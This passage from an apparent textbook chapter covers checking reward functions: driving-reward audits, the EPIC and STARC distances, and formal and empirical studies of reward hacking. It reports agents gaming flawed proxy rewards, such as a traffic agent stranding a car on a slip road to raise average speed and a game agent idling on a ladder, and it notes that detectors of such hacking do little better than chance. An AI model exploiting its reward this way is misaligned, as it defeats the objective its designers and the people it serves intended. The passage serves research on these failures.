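| poor | poor | The reward probably specifies the wrong task. |

If both planners do poorly, more computing time is unlikely to help, and the designer needs to reconsider what the reward pays for.

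## Checking a reward function against the intended objective

Invariance results can't show that a reward function matches the intended objective. If the basic rewards make the delivery robot leave every parcel on the shelf, potential-based shaping will only help it settle on that policy sooner, so the designer has to check those rewards separately. Some of these checks don't need a planner.

### Trajectories that anyone would rank the same way

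The easiest check is to compare the total rewards of two trajectories whose ranking is obvious. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used it to audit published rewards for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers on learning to drive and examined ten closely. They usually had help from the papers' authors, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

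"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examined reward functions from ten papers, comparing the return for a car that stays parked with the return for one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. This can happen when the reward for driving halfway is larger than the penalty for crashing.

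A reward that passes this test can still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues calculated the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p G(arrival) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose a car earns 10 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, earns nothing while parked and loses 200 in a crash. Arriving is worth 100 and crashing halfway is worth 50 − 200 = −150, so driving is worth the same as staying parked when the probability of arriving is 0.6. At that probability, an average of three trips in five arrive and two end in a crash, which is one crash every 20 kilometres. To make driving worthwhile only when the car averages more than a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 10 million.

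Under all nine published rewards, a car could crash at least 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver does, and still score as well as staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. The optimal policy may also crash much less often than this, since every crash still lowers the score.

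One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that a learning agent that drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or reducing the penalty early in training and restoring it later. This is less of a problem for a planner with a good model, because it can simulate crashes instead of having them.

The audit also found shaping terms in at least 13 of the 19 papers, although deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement. For example, some rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, even to get away from an erratic driver. Eight of these 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the rest of the reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy, and only two acknowledged using it.

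A designer can use the same arithmetic to diagnose odd behaviour in a finished planner. The designer calculates the return of the odd trajectory and of a copy edited just enough to remove the oddity. If the odd trajectory has the higher return, the fault is probably in the reward rather than the search.

Comparing policies can also expose a poor measure. Suppose a car earns reward for the fraction of the route it completes. A policy that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward as one that completes half of all trips and cancels the rest before they start, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

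### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who revises a reward may want to know how much the revision matters. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, because doubling every reward changes them all without affecting which policy is best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores scaling and potential-based shaping. The calculation has three steps:

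1. Remove any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s') with R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ], where S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn at random.
2. Choose a set of transitions and calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across them.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The first step works because raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s') and the average of R(s, A, S') by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

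In one small grid, two rewards had the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeded, so running a planner there would not have revealed a difference between them. But the EPIC distance between them was 0.27, and the difference mattered once the agent could slip, because one reward then made it worth staying further from a cliff.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the return a designer can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most

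16K ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards, and K is larger when the chosen transitions poorly cover those that the optimal policies produce. The bound can be very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1, two policies can never differ by more than 200, so in this worst case the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.000003.

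EPIC did better in practice than this suggests. Gleave and colleagues used it to measure the distance between a maze's true reward and several learned rewards, then trained agents on each. They repeated the training in a second maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random transitions | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, mixture | True return, first maze | True return, second maze |
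|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The researchers designed Mirage to fool the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Neither a randomly moving agent nor an expert goes there often, so transitions from either made Mirage look almost perfect. Only the mixture revealed the problem. A designer should therefore include transitions from unusual behaviour as well as good behaviour.

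*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can also evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. The paper proposes a method that uses the environment's transition probabilities. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also use these probabilities, and they ignore S'-redistribution, the harmless movement of reward between an action's possible outcomes.

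STARC is a family of distances between reward functions. For each reward, one version takes each action's value under a fixed policy and subtracts the policy's average value in that state. It then divides the results by their overall size and measures how far apart the two rewards are. Suppose the robot at the gap can take the detour, jump or give up, and the fixed policy picks one at random. The original values of 7.55, 7.0 and 0 average 4.85, so subtracting the average leaves 2.70, 2.15 and −4.85.

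| Reward | Detour | Jump | Give up | Adjusted values | Distance from original (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.55 | 7.0 | 0 | 2.70, 2.15, −4.85 | 0 |
| With potentials of 5 and 9 | 2.55 | 2.0 | −5 | 2.70, 2.15, −4.85 | 0 |
| With a penalty of 20 for jumping | 7.55 | −13 | 0 | 9.37, −11.18, 1.82 | 1.47 |

The STARC distance between two reward functions is zero only when they rank all policies in the same order. The penalty changes that order, so the distance is positive even though the detour stays optimal.

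Skalse and colleagues prove that if the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

U × (best return − worst return) × distance

under the first reward, where U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch really would be costly. EPIC has no such lower bound. In a test with 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

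The estimates are less reliable when states are continuous. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the correct distance was 0. The ranking of the other rewards was still sensible. Both methods also need a second reward for comparison, so a designer who has only one can't use them to check it.

### Rewards that fail under stronger optimisation

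A reward may work well with a weak planner and badly with a strong one. Researchers often call a written reward a "proxy" when it stands in for the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Improving the return of an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers the true return.

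In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two, which have a true reward of 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always makes a definite choice of rooms.

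If the robot can choose at random, that proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 0.9, and none otherwise, scores 1.8 on the proxy and 2.7 on the true reward. Always cleaning just the attic and bedroom scores 2 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, although it leaves the house dirtier on average.

Almost every proxy reward is hackable, meaning that it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best policy and the worst one. An agent that chooses randomly between those two at the start can get any expected return between theirs, depending on the probabilities it uses. For any other policy, one such mixture therefore matches its return under the true reward, and one matches its return under the proxy. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one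 reward and loses to it under the other, so the proxy is hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The argument uses policies that remember their initial random choice, but Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies without memory. The result also holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there are always some unhackable proxies that simplify or refine the true ranking.

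Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the two rewards differ only in how they rank policies that are nearly equal in value, or policies that no planner would find. Finding out whether hacking actually happens requires running the optimiser.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were among the first to test the effects of flawed rewards systematically. They trained agents with nine such rewards on four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. On some tasks, they also tested longer training, finer control and better sensors. True return fell with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

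In one traffic task, the designers wanted a short average commute but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto a busy motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never completed their commute.

The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where hacking occurred, so a good correlation on ordinary behaviour is only weak evidence that hacking won't occur. The count of five also depends partly on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin task, the "flawed" reward minimised the patient's health risk and the "true" one minimised the cost of treatment, but some patients would consider the health reward the true one.

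For a planner, the equivalent test is to increase the search depth or computing time in steps and record both returns. If the written reward's return keeps rising while the objective return falls, the planner is exploiting the reward. When the objective return can't be measured, a person has to look at the behaviour, as BIRD's human raters did. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this step by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from a trusted policy's. Every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

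Later work defines reward hacking less strictly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy, so the designer only has to compare the new policy with the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a version of this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that optimising its corrected rewards never produces a policy worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is useful, but a policy can meet it and still be far from the best available.

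### Mistaking a useful state for a good one

People often approve of a state because of what it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm can result when a reward includes even a little of this approval. Their example has three states:

- A waiting state, with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε and leads to the stepping stone.
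- A stepping stone, with a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- A goal, with a large reward M. From here the agent always returns to the waiting state.

The aim is the highest average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the best possible policy is to keep going round. Each round takes about 100 steps of waiting, plus one step at the stepping stone and one at the goal, so the agent averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step.

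Now suppose the designer scores the stepping stone at 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. Going round averages 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying at the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Even a smaller error can make staying at the stepping stone optimal. At these settings, the optimal value of the stepping stone is about 18.6 higher than that of the waiting state. Mixing 93% true reward with 7% of this value gives the stepping stone a reward of about 0.37, and staying there is still optimal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

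Potential-based shaping can reward the same progress without this problem. If the waiting state, stepping stone and goal have potentials of 0, 19 and 20, the agent receives 19 on reaching the stepping stone, 1 more on reaching the goal, and −20 on returning to the waiting state, for a total of zero. Staying at the stepping stone earns a shaping reward of 19 − 19 = 0.

| Policy | True reward per step | Stepping stone scored at 1 | True reward plus potentials |
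|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the stepping stone | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay in the waiting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who wants to encourage useful states should therefore put their usefulness in the potential and keep it out of the reward.

Checking a reward function is harder when a program learns it from people's choices. The standard method assumes that people choose between short clips by comparing the total reward in each. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the program treats expected future reward as present reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, optimising this learned reward leads the agent to stay at the stepping stone for nearly any M above 1 when ε is small.

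In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, but that example suggests that the risk is greatest when the agent can reach the real goal only rarely and can stay indefinitely in a state that leads to it.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

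A designer who can't rule out mistakes in a reward function could build a planner that doesn't take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. The planner infers which true rewards would explain the designer's choice, using the model that Ratner and colleagues later applied to several environments at once.

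Suppose the delivery robot's designer considered only dry floors, and the robot comes across a wet one. Any reward for wet floors would have produced the same behaviour in the original building, so the planner can't infer the intended value. It might treat −20, 0 and 5 as equally likely. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one wet patch, while a dry route takes 10 steps. At −1 per step and an average of −5 for the wet patch, the short route is worth −9 and the dry one −10, so a planner that maximises the average takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the planner choose the route with the best worst case, which is the dry one here because the short one could be worth −24.

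"Inverse Reward Design" tests a planner that treats the given reward as evidence about the intended objective. The test uses a grid world whose designer had not anticipated lava. The training map had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of the test map was lava. The planner entered lava much less often than one that maximized the reward as written. The task was harder for both planners when the reward relied on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for the target.

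The main objection to inverse reward design is that it makes planners too cautious. A planner that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good outcomes as well as dangers such as lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. Interpreting one reward also requires solving many planning problems, and the method fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise requires a prior probability for each possible true reward.

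The method also assumes that the designer's reward works roughly as intended in the original environment. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, it could help with the 11 rewards that failed only in the harder layout, but the assumption would be false for the five that failed even in the easier one.

### Constraints and separate objectives

A designer can also keep crashes out of the reward sum by setting a limit on them instead of a penalty, as Roy's thesis explores. Skalse and colleagues list such constraints among the alternatives to maximising a reward. But a limit gives the planner no incentive to reduce crashes any further. For example, the delivery robot's fastest policy under a 1% crash limit used up the whole allowance. A planner can also exploit a badly measured limit, such as one that counts only reported crashes, just as it can exploit a badly measured reward.

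Keeping the objectives separate lets the designer postpone choosing the weights. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel, whose price changes often. If a driving agent has learned policies with different fuel use, the owner can switch policies when the price changes, perhaps without further training. But someone still has to combine the objectives before the car can drive, and that combination needs the same checks as any other reward.

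### What a single reward cannot express

The usual kind of reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current transition. In 2021, Abel and colleagues showed that Markov rewards cannot produce every possible ranking of policies or trajectories, so they cannot express some preferences. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two rooms, in which a robot starts in either room with equal probability and can stay or switch on each step. It has four deterministic policies, which are to always go to room 1, always go to room 2, always stay, or always switch. There are 24 ways to rank these policies, and with γ = 0.5, Markov rewards can produce only 12 of them.

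Suppose the designer wants the robot to have a fixed base and doesn't mind which room it is. Both of the "always go to" policies should then rank above staying put and switching. But adding up the discounted rewards shows that, whatever the rewards are,

J(room 1) + J(room 2) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch),

where J is a policy's expected return. The average of the two fixed-base policies is therefore always a weighted average of the other two, so they can't both be better than both of the others.

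Adding memory to the state helps only partly. If the state records whether the robot has already moved, the designer can reward its first move and penalize any later ones heavily. The four policies then rank correctly, but memory also makes a fifth policy possible, which is to move once wherever the robot starts. This policy gets more reward than any of the four and leaves the robot without a fixed base. Picking a room is simpler for the designer, because a reward can always make one chosen policy optimal.
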